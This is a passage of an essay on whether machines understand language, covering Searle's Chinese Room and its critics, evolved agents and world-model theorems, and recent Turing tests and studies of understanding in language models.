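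Suppose the clock prints the time on a paper tape in symbols the man doesn't recognise. The room will then tell the right time, but the man won't know that anyone has asked for it. Searle's answer to the robot reply applies here too. The man has more symbols to work with, but he still doesn't know what any of them mean.

Added inputs can therefore correct the room's answers, but whether they also bring understanding depends on the kind of understanding meant. In the functional sense, the room now understands questions about the time better than it did. But a clock doesn't settle whether the room's symbol for three o'clock is now about three o'clock, or whether anyone consciously grasps that meaning. The same questions arose about the robot. Even with a clock, a man who needs 6,300 years for each word-piece would give a time that was out of date before he finished his answer.

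### The luminous room

The room's slowness has so far been a reason to doubt that it could do what Searle says. Some critics instead use it to question our intuition that the room understands nothing. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If Dennett is right that the slow room has no mind, our intuition about it is correct, and the mistake is to apply that intuition to fast computers. But if the intuition is unreliable, the slow room may understand Chinese.

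The best-known argument against trusting the feeling is an analogy with light. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) imagined a critic trying to refute James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this should produce electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The critic concludes that such waves are not enough for light, and finds it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

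His mistake is easy to see today. A moving magnet changes the magnetic field around it, and the changing magnetic field produces an electric field. The two fields spread outwards together as a wave at 300,000 kilometres per second. If the man moves the magnet up and down once per second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the moon. Green light has waves about half a thousandth of a millimetre long and oscillates about 5 × 10¹⁴ times per second, so the magnet would have to move that many times faster to produce it. The magnet also gives off hardly any energy. Even if its waves were stronger, the eye could not detect them, because light comes in packets whose energy is proportional to the frequency, and packets at this frequency have too little energy to change the molecules in the retina.

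The waves in the dark room correspond to the symbol-handling in Searle's room, and visible light corresponds to understanding. The Churchlands argue that the room's apparent lack of understanding doesn't prove that handling symbols can never produce it, just as the darkness doesn't prove that light isn't an electromagnetic wave. They use the analogy only to challenge Searle's confidence that syntax can never be enough for semantics. They agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because they think it computes in the wrong way. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, they pointed out, yet the programs of the 1980s took far longer than a brain to recognise an object. They expected a thinking machine to need a parallel design more like the brain's.

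The psychologist Steven Pinker applied the analogy to speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that Searle slowed the computations until we no longer think of them as understanding, just as the man with the magnet slows the waves until we can no longer see them.

Searle replied that the analogy fails because light is a physical phenomenon with physical causes, while symbols have no causal powers beyond triggering the next step of the program. He also insisted that defenders of strong AI cannot appeal to the physical properties of the machine that runs the program, such as its speed. A program determines the order of its steps but not how long they take, so anyone who says that understanding requires a certain speed has added a physical condition to the program. Dennett accepts this condition because he thinks the right program has to run fast enough for the world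 it deals with.

The two rooms also differ in what happens when we speed them up. If the man could move his magnet 5 × 10¹⁴ times per second, the room would light up and his critic would have to concede. If Searle could follow his rules that fast, his answers in Chinese would come sooner but be no better, since he assumed from the start that they were as good as a native speaker's. Physicists can also detect electromagnetic waves that nobody can see, as Heinrich Hertz did in the late 1880s, but we have no comparable instrument for faint understanding. The analogy therefore weakens Searle's claim that he can simply see that the room doesn't understand, but it gives us no reason to think that the room does.

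### How much is in the program?

Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that Searle's story persuades us only because we imagine too simple a program. We picture a man exchanging a squiggle for a squoggle, and it seems obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Dennett asked readers to picture a real conversation instead. A judge tells the room a joke about an Irishman who gets three wishes from a genie. The Irishman asks for a pint of Guinness, and his glass keeps refilling itself as he drinks. Asked for his second wish, he says he'll have another one of these. The room replies that it laughed in spite of itself but finds ethnic jokes in bad taste. When the judge insists on an explanation of the joke, the room says that someone with a bottomless glass has no reason to want a second one.

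Dennett thought that a program able to do this would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated, with many layers, a great deal of knowledge about the world and about its own replies and motives, and some idea of what the judge wanted and was likely to say next. Searle never denied that a program could contain all this, but his story doesn't encourage readers to think about it. Once they do, Dennett argued, it is no longer obvious that the billions of steps don't add up to understanding. He joked that if complexity made no difference, there would be a much shorter argument against strong AI: a pocket calculator doesn't understand Chinese, and any computer is just a giant pocket calculator, so no computer could understand Chinese.

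Searle thought that making the computation more complex would not produce understanding. In 1990 he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers, who do the work of the nodes and connections in a network modelled on the brain. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the whole gym to learn what the words mean. He was right that one man working alone could compute anything the gym can, although the man would take much longer.

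The Churchlands answered that a gym is far too small. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, so simulating the whole brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of over 10,000 Earths. They believed such a crowd might well think if someone could organise it. We can't picture 10¹⁴ people at work, so we shouldn't put much trust in our feeling that they would understand nothing, though the number alone doesn't show that they would understand anything.

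Harnad has complained that some of Searle's critics make a cult of speed, as if computation would turn into thought once it ran fast enough, much as water turns into steam at a certain temperature. He calls this speculation, not a counterargument, and says the same of the idea that a program needs only the right degree of complexity. His complaint is fair against anyone who offers speed or complexity as proof that a computer understands. It is less fair to Dennett, who used complexity to argue that Searle's conclusion isn't obvious, which doesn't require proving it false.

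Maudlin's own argument is a further problem for those who rely on complexity. He imagined a very complicated machine called Klara, which keeps its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. For one particular arrangement of full and empty troughs, we could work out beforehand every change Klara would make. A simple mechanical arm could then make the same changes by moving along the row once, filling some troughs and emptying others. The arm doesn't respond to what is in the troughs, so it isn't running Klara's program. Maudlin then added many copies of Klara, each jammed by a block of wood, and put a float in each trough that would release one of the copies if the water was at the wrong level. The whole machine, which he called Olympia, would respond correctly to any arrangement of the troughs, so it does run the program. But if every trough is as expected, no float moves,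 the copies stay jammed, and the arm does exactly what it did before.

Maudlin assumed that whether a machine is conscious at a given moment depends only on what is physically happening in it then. The jammed copies do nothing, so if the arm alone isn't conscious, adding them can't make Olympia conscious. He concluded that running the right program can't be what makes anything conscious. Someone who thinks complexity matters to consciousness therefore has to explain how complicated machinery can matter while it is idle.

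Functional understanding is different because it is an ability to respond correctly in a range of cases, and Olympia has that ability only because the idle copies are there. Natural selection would favour them for the same reason. An animal with only the arm would do well until something unexpected happened, and then it might die.

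## Does selection for behaviour alone produce inner models?

Natural selection does not favour machinery that an animal never needs. A frog that gets enough to eat by snapping at small dark moving things would gain nothing by also tracking where each fly was heading. Dennett thought that most of the clever behaviour in nature comes from simple routines like this, and that the animals don't understand why the routines work. He called this "competence without comprehension".

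Dennett, in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, traced the idea of competence without understanding to Darwin and Turing. The title comes from an early critic of Darwin, who complained that Darwin's theory allows a perfect and beautiful machine to be made without anyone knowing how to make it. Dennett thought the critic had described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. Turing later showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is, much like the man in Levesque's Summation Room.

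In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett compared a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look surprisingly alike, but Gaudí had drawings and reasons, while no termite knows what the mound is for. Dennett held that we shouldn't credit an animal with comprehension if we can explain its competence without assuming any.

Dennett held that comprehension consists of competences and comes in degrees. He did not think it was an illusion, or an extra ingredient that some creatures have and others lack. He described four grades of creature. A Darwinian creature has fixed responses from birth. A Skinnerian creature tries things and repeats whatever works. A Popperian creature tests ideas in its head before acting, so a bad idea can fail without killing the creature. A Gregorian creature also thinks with tools from others, such as words, numbers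 and maps. According to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of the book, Dennett thought that cultural evolution supplied these tools and so turned people into designers who comprehend what they are doing.

A creature needs a world model to try out an idea in its head. A world model is a set of inner states that track how things are and how they change, and that the creature uses to choose what to do. If selection for behaviour alone can produce world models, it can produce a good part of what Dennett meant by comprehension.

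### The wasp and the cricket

For thirty years, Dennett's standard example of a mindless routine was a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, brings it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is checking, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the version Dennett quoted, by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, this happened forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent.

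Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to its sources and found that retellings had left out much of the evidence. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, did give up after forty trials with one wasp. But in another colony of the same species, wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American species, and their wasp stopped checking after four to seven moves. The book from which Wooldridge apparently took the story mentions the Peckhams' result in the next sentence.

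In 1985, Jane Brockmann reported a more careful test in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps rechecked the burrow every time, ten stopped rechecking it, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

Wasps that keep checking the burrow may benefit from doing so. Brockmann pointed out that prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it into the tunnel backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some go into the burrow because they need to turn round there. An extra check takes little time, while a stuck cricket may waste a whole hunt. A wasp that always checks could therefore have more young than one that sometimes skips it, even if an entomologist occasionally keeps her checking for an afternoon.

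Digger wasps can also behave much more flexibly. Around 1940, Gerard Baerends and his future wife studied a species that looks after several nests at once. The wasp first visits a nest without food, then later brings more or fewer caterpillars depending on what she found there. The researchers confirmed this by changing the contents of artificial nests. A single visit affected what the wasp did for the rest of the day and even into the next, so she must carry some record of what each nest needs while she is out hunting. Yet the same wasp also relies on a fixed routine, which she repeated up to twenty times when Baerends moved her caterpillar away from the entrance.

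### Catching the small blocks

Researchers can breed simple agents in a computer and select them only for what they do. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) did this in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, using a game a little like Tetris. A block falls diagonally through a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and an agent on the bottom row can step left or right. The agent has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four sensors look straight up, with a gap two squares wide in the middle, so a small block can vanish from view and most sensor readings could come from a block of either size. The agent also has to work out which way the block is drifting, which it can't do from a single reading.

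Each agent had an artificial genome that specified the connections between the 16 elements of its brain. In each generation, the program tested 100 agents on all 80 possible starting positions. An agent with one more success than a rival left about 21% more offspring on average, and mutations then changed some of the offspring's genomes. Each run lasted 10,000 generations, and there were 200 runs for each of two kinds of brain. The two kinds were "Markov brains", whose elements are either on or off and follow logical rules built from AND, OR and NOT, and artificial neural networks, whose elements add up weighted signals.

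To find out whether the agents had come to represent their surroundings, Marstaller and colleagues calculated

R = H(E : M | S).

R is the information that an agent's inner states M share with its environment E, beyond what its sensors S currently show. Suppose blocks drift left and right equally often and the sensors currently show nothing. If one of the agent's inner elements always records the direction correctly, R is 1 bit. If it records the direction correctly nine times out of ten, R is about 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, R is zero. A camera would also score zero, because it holds only what is in front of it.

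The program selected agents only for their scores, but R rose over the generations in both kinds of brain. The Markov brains did better, evolving to play perfectly in 18 of their 200 runs, and their runs that ended with a higher R tended to end with a higher score (the rank correlation was 0.55). Their movements came to depend less on the latest sensor readings and more on their inner states. Those states carried the most information about how things had been two steps earlier, and an agent needs about two steps to see which way a block is moving.

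The best neural network got 77 of the 80 trials right, but R did not correlate significantly with the final score among these networks. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that such networks have more trouble storing information. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018) found that Markov brains kept their information about the world in a few elements, while other networks spread it across all their elements and coped less well with noise.

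The rise in R is not very surprising, because an agent needs memory to play this game well. The researchers also decided in advance which features of the environment to look for, such as the block's size and direction. But selection for catching the right blocks was enough to produce memories of where the blocks had been going, without any reward for remembering.

### When a simple brain will do

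In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) varied how much memory the game required. Their agents, called animats, had two sensors, two motors and at most four elements in between. Populations of 100 evolved for 60,000 generations, with 50 runs for each of four tasks.

The researchers measured Φ (phi), which is roughly how much cutting a brain's network in two at its weakest point would change the way its elements affect one another. Φ is zero if the brain consists of separate modules or if signals pass through it in only one direction. If its elements influence each other in loops, Φ is greater than zero and the brain counts as integrated.

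| Block sizes to catch | Block sizes to avoid | Best score, modular brain | Best score, integrated brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 96.1% | 100% (briefly, in one run) |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In the easiest task, a block of size 3 can set off both sensors at once but a block of size 1 cannot, so an animat can tell them apart immediately. Thirteen runs ended with perfect animats, seven of them modular and six integrated. In the next task, neither block can set off both sensors, so the animat has to remember what it saw. Twenty-two runs ended with perfect animats, 16 of them integrated. In the hardest task, all eight runs that scored above 90% produced integrated brains. Disabling one sensor in the easiest task also increased integration, because the animats then had to rely more on memory.

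The modular brains also had memory. Even in the easiest task, an animat must compare a block's position at two moments to tell which way it is drifting, and the modular brains did this with single elements that fed their output back into themselves. A brain with a Φ of zero may therefore still keep track of the world, because Φ measures how a brain is organised.

The measure comes from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information. Giulio Tononi, who co-wrote the paper, devised the theory, and many neuroscientists reject it. If it is right, the seven modular winners of the easiest task were unconscious and the six integrated winners had a tiny amount of experience. Selection could not favour either group, since they all scored 100%, as Harnad would expect.

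In the harder tasks, selection favoured the integrated brains because they could do more with only four elements. Albantakis and colleagues note that a modular brain could in principle solve any of these tasks if it had enough elements and enough time. In the mutation story, the mindless design needs less machinery than the conscious one. If integrated information theory is right, the animat results suggest the opposite, because a mindless design needs more machinery to match an integrated one. Someone who rejects the theory can still conclude that limits on brain size affect what kind of brain evolves, even when selection acts only on behaviour.

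### Must a good controller be a model?

These experiments concern a few simple games. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby tried to prove a more general claim in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby argued that, among the best regulators, the simplest always responds the same way to the same state of the system, and they counted this matching of responses to states as a model.

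The good regulator theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that the best regulator has a fixed response to each state, but the response may be the same for all of them. A wedge that holds a door open in any wind "responds" to every gust in the same way, so by this standard it is a model of the wind, even though nobody could learn anything about the wind by studying the wedge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this kind of objection.

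The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view from Conant and Ashby. He argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of consulting an internal model. His robots worked this way and behaved about as cleverly as insects. Refuting him would require showing that a wider range of abilities is impossible without a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result of this kind for agents that cope with changes to their surroundings. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is more than one half. We want to find out from her behaviour how likely she thinks rain is on an ordinary day. We tell her that a machine will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the ordinary chance of rain is p, the total chance is now q + (1 − q)p. We raise q gradually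 and find that she starts taking her umbrella when q reaches 0.375. At that point

0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5,

so p is 0.2. We can also learn what she thinks causes what. A falling barometer usually means rain, but if we tell her that somebody has pushed the needle down by hand, she leaves her umbrella at home. She evidently doesn't think that barometers cause rain.

Richens and Everitt generalised this. Their agent makes one decision, which does not affect its environment, and the best decision depends on the environment. If we know what the agent would decide after each of a large class of changes to the environment, and it always decides best, then in almost all cases we can work out the true causes of whatever matters to it and their probabilities. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the model we get is slightly inaccurate. The converse also holds, since anyone with an accurate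 causal model can work out the best decision after such changes. A follow-up, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists among its references, claims the same result for agents whose decisions do affect their environment.

### Ten burgers

The 2025 theorem concerns an agent that stays in one environment but can pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The chance that a given action has a given result never changes. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, with at most n sub-goals in a sequence. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, and δ is zero for a perfect agent.

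Imagine a robot cook whose flipped burgers land properly 30% of the time. We don't know this figure and cannot look inside the robot. We let it choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then land at most r of its next ten burgers, or press a green button and then land more than r. It has to flip every burger in the usual way, so it can improve its chances only by pressing the right button.

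| r | Chance of landing at most r | Chance of landing more than r | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | red |

If the robot switches from green to red when r reaches 3, the chance that a burger lands properly must be between about 0.26 and 0.36. If we ask about 1,000 burgers instead of ten, it will switch at 300, which narrows the chance to between 0.2996 and 0.3006. The robot doesn't have to be perfect. With ten burgers, pressing the wrong button would always cut its chance of success by more than a third, so a robot that always achieves 90% of the best possible chance will still switch at 3.

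By asking similar questions about every action in every state, we could build up a complete table of what leads to what. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each entry, where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the robot achieves only half the best possible chance of success, so δ is 0.5. If each goal has 11 sub-goals, the estimate could be wrong by 0.29, which makes it nearly useless, but with 1,001 sub-goals the error is at most 0.03. So an agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it does reasonably well at very long tasks.

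They also prove that an agent needs no such model if it only pursues goals whose success or failure depends only on its next action. A cook who wants to flip one burger, and can use either a spatula or tongs, needs to know which works better but not how often either works. The frog is in much the same position when it snaps at a fly.

Theorists call results like these selection theorems because they describe what any system must be like if it survives selection for performance. The subtitle of *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) includes the term. Richens and colleagues apply their theorem to animals. They argue that an animal needs a model of the world if failing a new task on the first try could kill it, and that we may not need to suppose that scarce food or a complicated social life drove the evolution of intelligence.

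Their argument assumes more than natural selection provides. The proof relies on choices such as whether to catch at most three flies or more than three, which no animal has ever had to make. A wasp can get through life with a few long routines in a fixed order. Still, the proof uses only a small number of goals, and other sets of goals would probably work as well. The researchers also trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from their behaviour were fairly accurate and improved as the agents became able to handle longer tasks. Animals also can't see everything that matters to them, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents with an incomplete view.

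### Does the model have to be inside?

Richens and colleagues claim only to have shown that a model exists in the agent's policy, the complete set of its responses to every situation and goal. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

This matters because the robot might look up every action in a table, as Block's machine looks up its replies. If the actions were good, we could still recover the 30% figure by questioning the robot about burgers, so the theorem would apply to it. But nothing in the robot would represent the chance that a burger lands.

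Such a table would be far too big to exist for any wide range of long tasks, so the information must be in some compact form. The obvious way to handle millions of different goals with a small brain is to store how the world works once and use it for all of them. This is a strong reason, though not a proof, to expect a world model in the full sense, with inner states that the agent uses. A small brain might instead get by on a clever mixture of rules that nobody would recognise as a model. When Marstaller and colleagues wrote out the logic of one perfect Markov brain, they got eight formulas that kept track of the block, but they could not explain in ordinary terms how the formulas worked.

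It also matters which world the model describes. A cook deals with burgers and pans, but the man in Searle's room deals only with pieces of paper passed in and out. If the room could steer conversations towards many different ends, the theorem would suggest that it contains a model of how people reply to Chinese messages, but not necessarily a model of hamburgers. Tracking what happens to hamburgers may be the best way to predict what people will write about them, but no theorem about goals and actions shows that it is the only way.

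### Searle's answer

Searle supposed that a system could do everything a person does without having a mind. The experiments and theorems make it hard to believe that such a system would be empty inside, as many readers picture it. A robot that dealt with fires, strangers and burned hamburgers as flexibly as we do would almost certainly contain something that kept track of them.

Searle's argument allows the system to contain inner models. He could put the robot's world model into the rule book, and the man would use it without knowing that it was about burgers, just as he moves the robot's arms without knowing it in Searle's answer to the robot reply. A weather forecaster's computer has an excellent model of storms, but few people think it understands what a storm is.

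The systems reply still applies here, and it is somewhat stronger than before. The forecaster's computer only prints its model's results for people to read, whereas the robot would use its model to get what it needs and would correct the model when burgers started landing differently. Dennett would say that the robot comprehends burgers to some degree, and Millikan would say that its states are about burgers if they persisted because they tracked burgers. Neither view shows that the robot consciously grasps anything. The theorems don't show this either, since they would apply whether or not it did.

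The results limit what the mutant in the mutation story could do without. It has to hunt, trade and quarrel as well as its neighbours do, so it still needs their model of the world. If understanding consists in having and using such a model, the mutant understands as much as anyone else. If understanding is something more, the mutant must keep the whole model and lose only the conscious grasp of it, and neither the animats nor the theorems give any reason to think that this loss would reduce the food it needs.

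## Do language models converse without understanding?

In Searle's room, hamburgers appear only as written symbols, and the same is mostly true of a language model's training data. To train a model, engineers break an enormous collection of writing into word-pieces. The model assigns a probability to every word-piece that could come next, and a program compares these probabilities with the actual next piece. Suppose the text runs "the hamburger arrived burned to a" and the next word is "crisp". If the model gave "crisp" the probability p, its penalty is −ln p, which is 3.9 when p is 0.02 and 0.1 when p is 0.9. The program then changes all the parameters slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of word-pieces. Companies then train the model on conversations that people have written or rated, and on problems whose answers a computer can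 check. Many recent models are also trained on pictures.

Nobody writes the rules a language model follows, which come from training. Schank's group wrote its restaurant script by hand, and the rule book Searle imagined in 1980 also had human authors. This makes no difference to Searle's argument, because the parameters stay fixed once training ends and a man could in principle do the arithmetic by hand. It matters more for the evolutionary question. Training resembles natural selection in that it acts only on what the model does, never on whether it understands. Language models therefore show what selection for talk alone can produce, although they learned from the talk of people who, most of us assume, did understand it.

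### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that no system could learn meaning from form alone, that is, from only the marks or sounds that make up expressions. They took meaning to be the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

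Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages are about, but it becomes good at predicting how the second speaker will reply to the first. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in the second speaker's place. It handles small talk well, because such talk follows patterns. Then a bear attacks the first speaker, who has only some sticks and asks for advice. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything, so Bender and Koller predicted that it would have nothing useful to say.

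Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got useless replies. Today's chatbots will tell you to stop running, back away slowly and hold up the sticks to look bigger. This isn't quite a fair test, because the internet is full of advice about bears and the octopus had overheard only two people. But programmers now routinely ask models for help with faults in software they wrote last week, and the help often works. The octopus argument has been a poor forecast of what systems trained mainly on text would be able to do.

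This leaves the octopus argument weaker than Searle's. Good answers from a machine don't count against Searle's argument, because it already assumes that the room gives good answers. The octopus argument appealed to engineers because the octopus's lack of meaning was supposed to cause a visible mistake. If a system trained like the octopus gives good advice, then either it has learned some meaning from form or good advice doesn't require meaning. In the second case, failing to give good advice about the bear would not have shown that the octopus lacked meaning.

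Bender and Koller's defenders can fairly reply that the argument was only about systems trained only on form. Pictures, ratings and checkable answers all give a model information that form alone does not, and the 2020 paper allowed that a system with such help might learn some meaning. But that same year GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, could already answer many questions like the one about the bear.

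Bender replies that success doesn't show understanding. In a 2023 essay, she asked readers to imagine that they can't read Thai and are in the National Library of Thailand, where somebody has removed every book that contains pictures or another language. With unlimited time, they might learn which strings of letters tend to follow which and write something a Thai reader would accept, but she argued that they still wouldn't know what it meant. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots machines for extruding synthetic text and say that readers supply the meaning.

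The library is a Chinese Room with more books, so proponents of the systems reply can answer it the same way. The point about readers explains why a vague or flattering answer can seem wise, but it is less convincing when a model repairs a program that then runs, because whether the program runs doesn't depend on how a reader interprets it.

### Letters without senses

Since 1989, Stevan Harnad has made a related argument that a machine probably couldn't pass even T2, the lifelong test by letter, without the senses and movements that T3 requires. He thought that a machine that had never heard or touched anything would eventually fail the test, perhaps when a pen pal described a strange noise from her bicycle. He added that if a mere computer did pass T2, Searle's argument would show that it understood nothing.

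Since then, Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) has conceded that none of us can honestly deny being surprised by what ChatGPT can do. Harnad still thinks ChatGPT doesn't understand, because it lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding", the connection between words and things that people get by seeing and handling them. He attributes its success to helpful constraints in language itself, which may show up only when a model has learned from a vast amount of text.

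Words can explain other words. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "striped horse". In 2016, Harnad and colleagues found that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the rest, so a person could learn that 1% from experience and everything else from definitions. A language model has the definitions without the experience, but it benefits from other people's experience, because those who wrote its training text had seen horses, and this affects how they used the word "horse".

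Nobody has strictly refuted the older prediction, because T2 lasts a lifetime and the published tests of chatbots last an hour or two at most. A model that accepts photographs also has a little of the sensory grounding Harnad asked for. But a system that had only read about the world turned out to converse in writing far better than his account suggested it would.

### Passing for human

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have run the best-known recent Turing tests. They first released their results in 2025, and *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the published version. Each judge typed to a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, and then said which was the person. The judges and their human partners were 126 students in one study and 158 people recruited online in another. Jones and Bergen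 told some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. A replication with 205 new participants allowed fifteen minutes instead of five.

| Machine | Played a character? | Length | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
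| ELIZA | no | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 minutes | 17% |

A perfect imitator would score 50%, because the judge could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so the judges noticed a difference between it and a person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who always reversed her verdict would have been right 73% of the time. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's remarks into questions, did slightly better than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can do vastly more, so the test evidently depends a great deal on manner. Bergen also says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly a measure of humanlikeness.

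The results still show that there is a compact method for holding an ordinary fifteen-minute conversation, since no list of stored answers could last nearly that long. The arguments about stored answers had left this open. The results don't settle whether anyone could use such a method without understanding.

Bergen also thought that the models could appear human but needed people to tell them how. The next test suggests that they can work this out themselves. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for passing as a Finn, after showing it the description of the game that the human players received. They expected it to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to learn from and spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. In 36 games, judges identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly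 16 times, and were undecided in the other three. So few games can't rule out that judges have some ability to tell the model from a human. Judges who would be right about twice as often as wrong in the long run could have produced these results.

The Finnish judges did worst when they went by language. Segersven and Henttonen give the example of a judge who asked both players what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The judge wrongly took the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial "gonna" for the human's, over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen. Judges who asked about memories, feelings and tastes did somewhat better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, which is where Harnad would expect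 it to have trouble.

Machines are easier to detect in other formats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people joined group discussions with several AI agents and identified the agents with high confidence. The agents' messages were more than three times as long as the people's. The Finnish experiment had removed this clue by telling the model how many words to write. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people picked out the real group conversation 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People detect machines more often in speech. Listeners in *Human or Machine?* (2026) judged about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45% on the same task.

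AI judges have since become much better at recognising AI writing. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the strongest current models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. If so, AI writing still differs from human writing in ways that most people overlook. A behavioural duplicate would have to fool every judge in every situation, and no language model is close to doing that.

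### Can it use what it can define?

A judge who chats with a model for a quarter of an hour learns little about how well it grasps any particular idea. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines this directly, and first explains why short exams work for people. People misunderstand an idea in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions are enough to reveal a misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake.

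They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant example as correct or incorrect, and f* is the right interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S with the property that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

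If a model can be confused and still pass a test that no confused human could pass, then an exam designed for people is not a valid test of models.

The researchers used definitions as their keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. Of these definitions, 94.2% were correct. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then answered that it didn't rhyme. Overall, the failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

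A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that doubling has inflated these figures. It is right about the first figure. Guessing gets half the recognition questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would give a rate of 1, and the models were wrong on about 28% of the questions. The post also halves the other two rates, but the paper says that only the recognition scores were rescaled, so the models did fail at 40% of those tasks.

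A better objection in the post is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students often memorise a definition and then can't apply it, so passing the keystone may not guarantee understanding even in humans. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that they think no informed person would make, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide. Some of the tasks may also be unfair to the models. A language model receives word-pieces and no sounds, so rhymes and syllables are harder for it than for us.

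A second experiment tests whether models are consistent with themselves, rather than comparing them with people. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and was later asked which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. In a related test, a Claude model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. Reasoning models did no better than the others on this test, and the LessWrong post describes this result as unexplained.

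Models have improved a great deal since those experiments. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, from May 2026, gives scores for hard science questions and for repairing faults in real software:

| Model | Science questions | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 74.9% |
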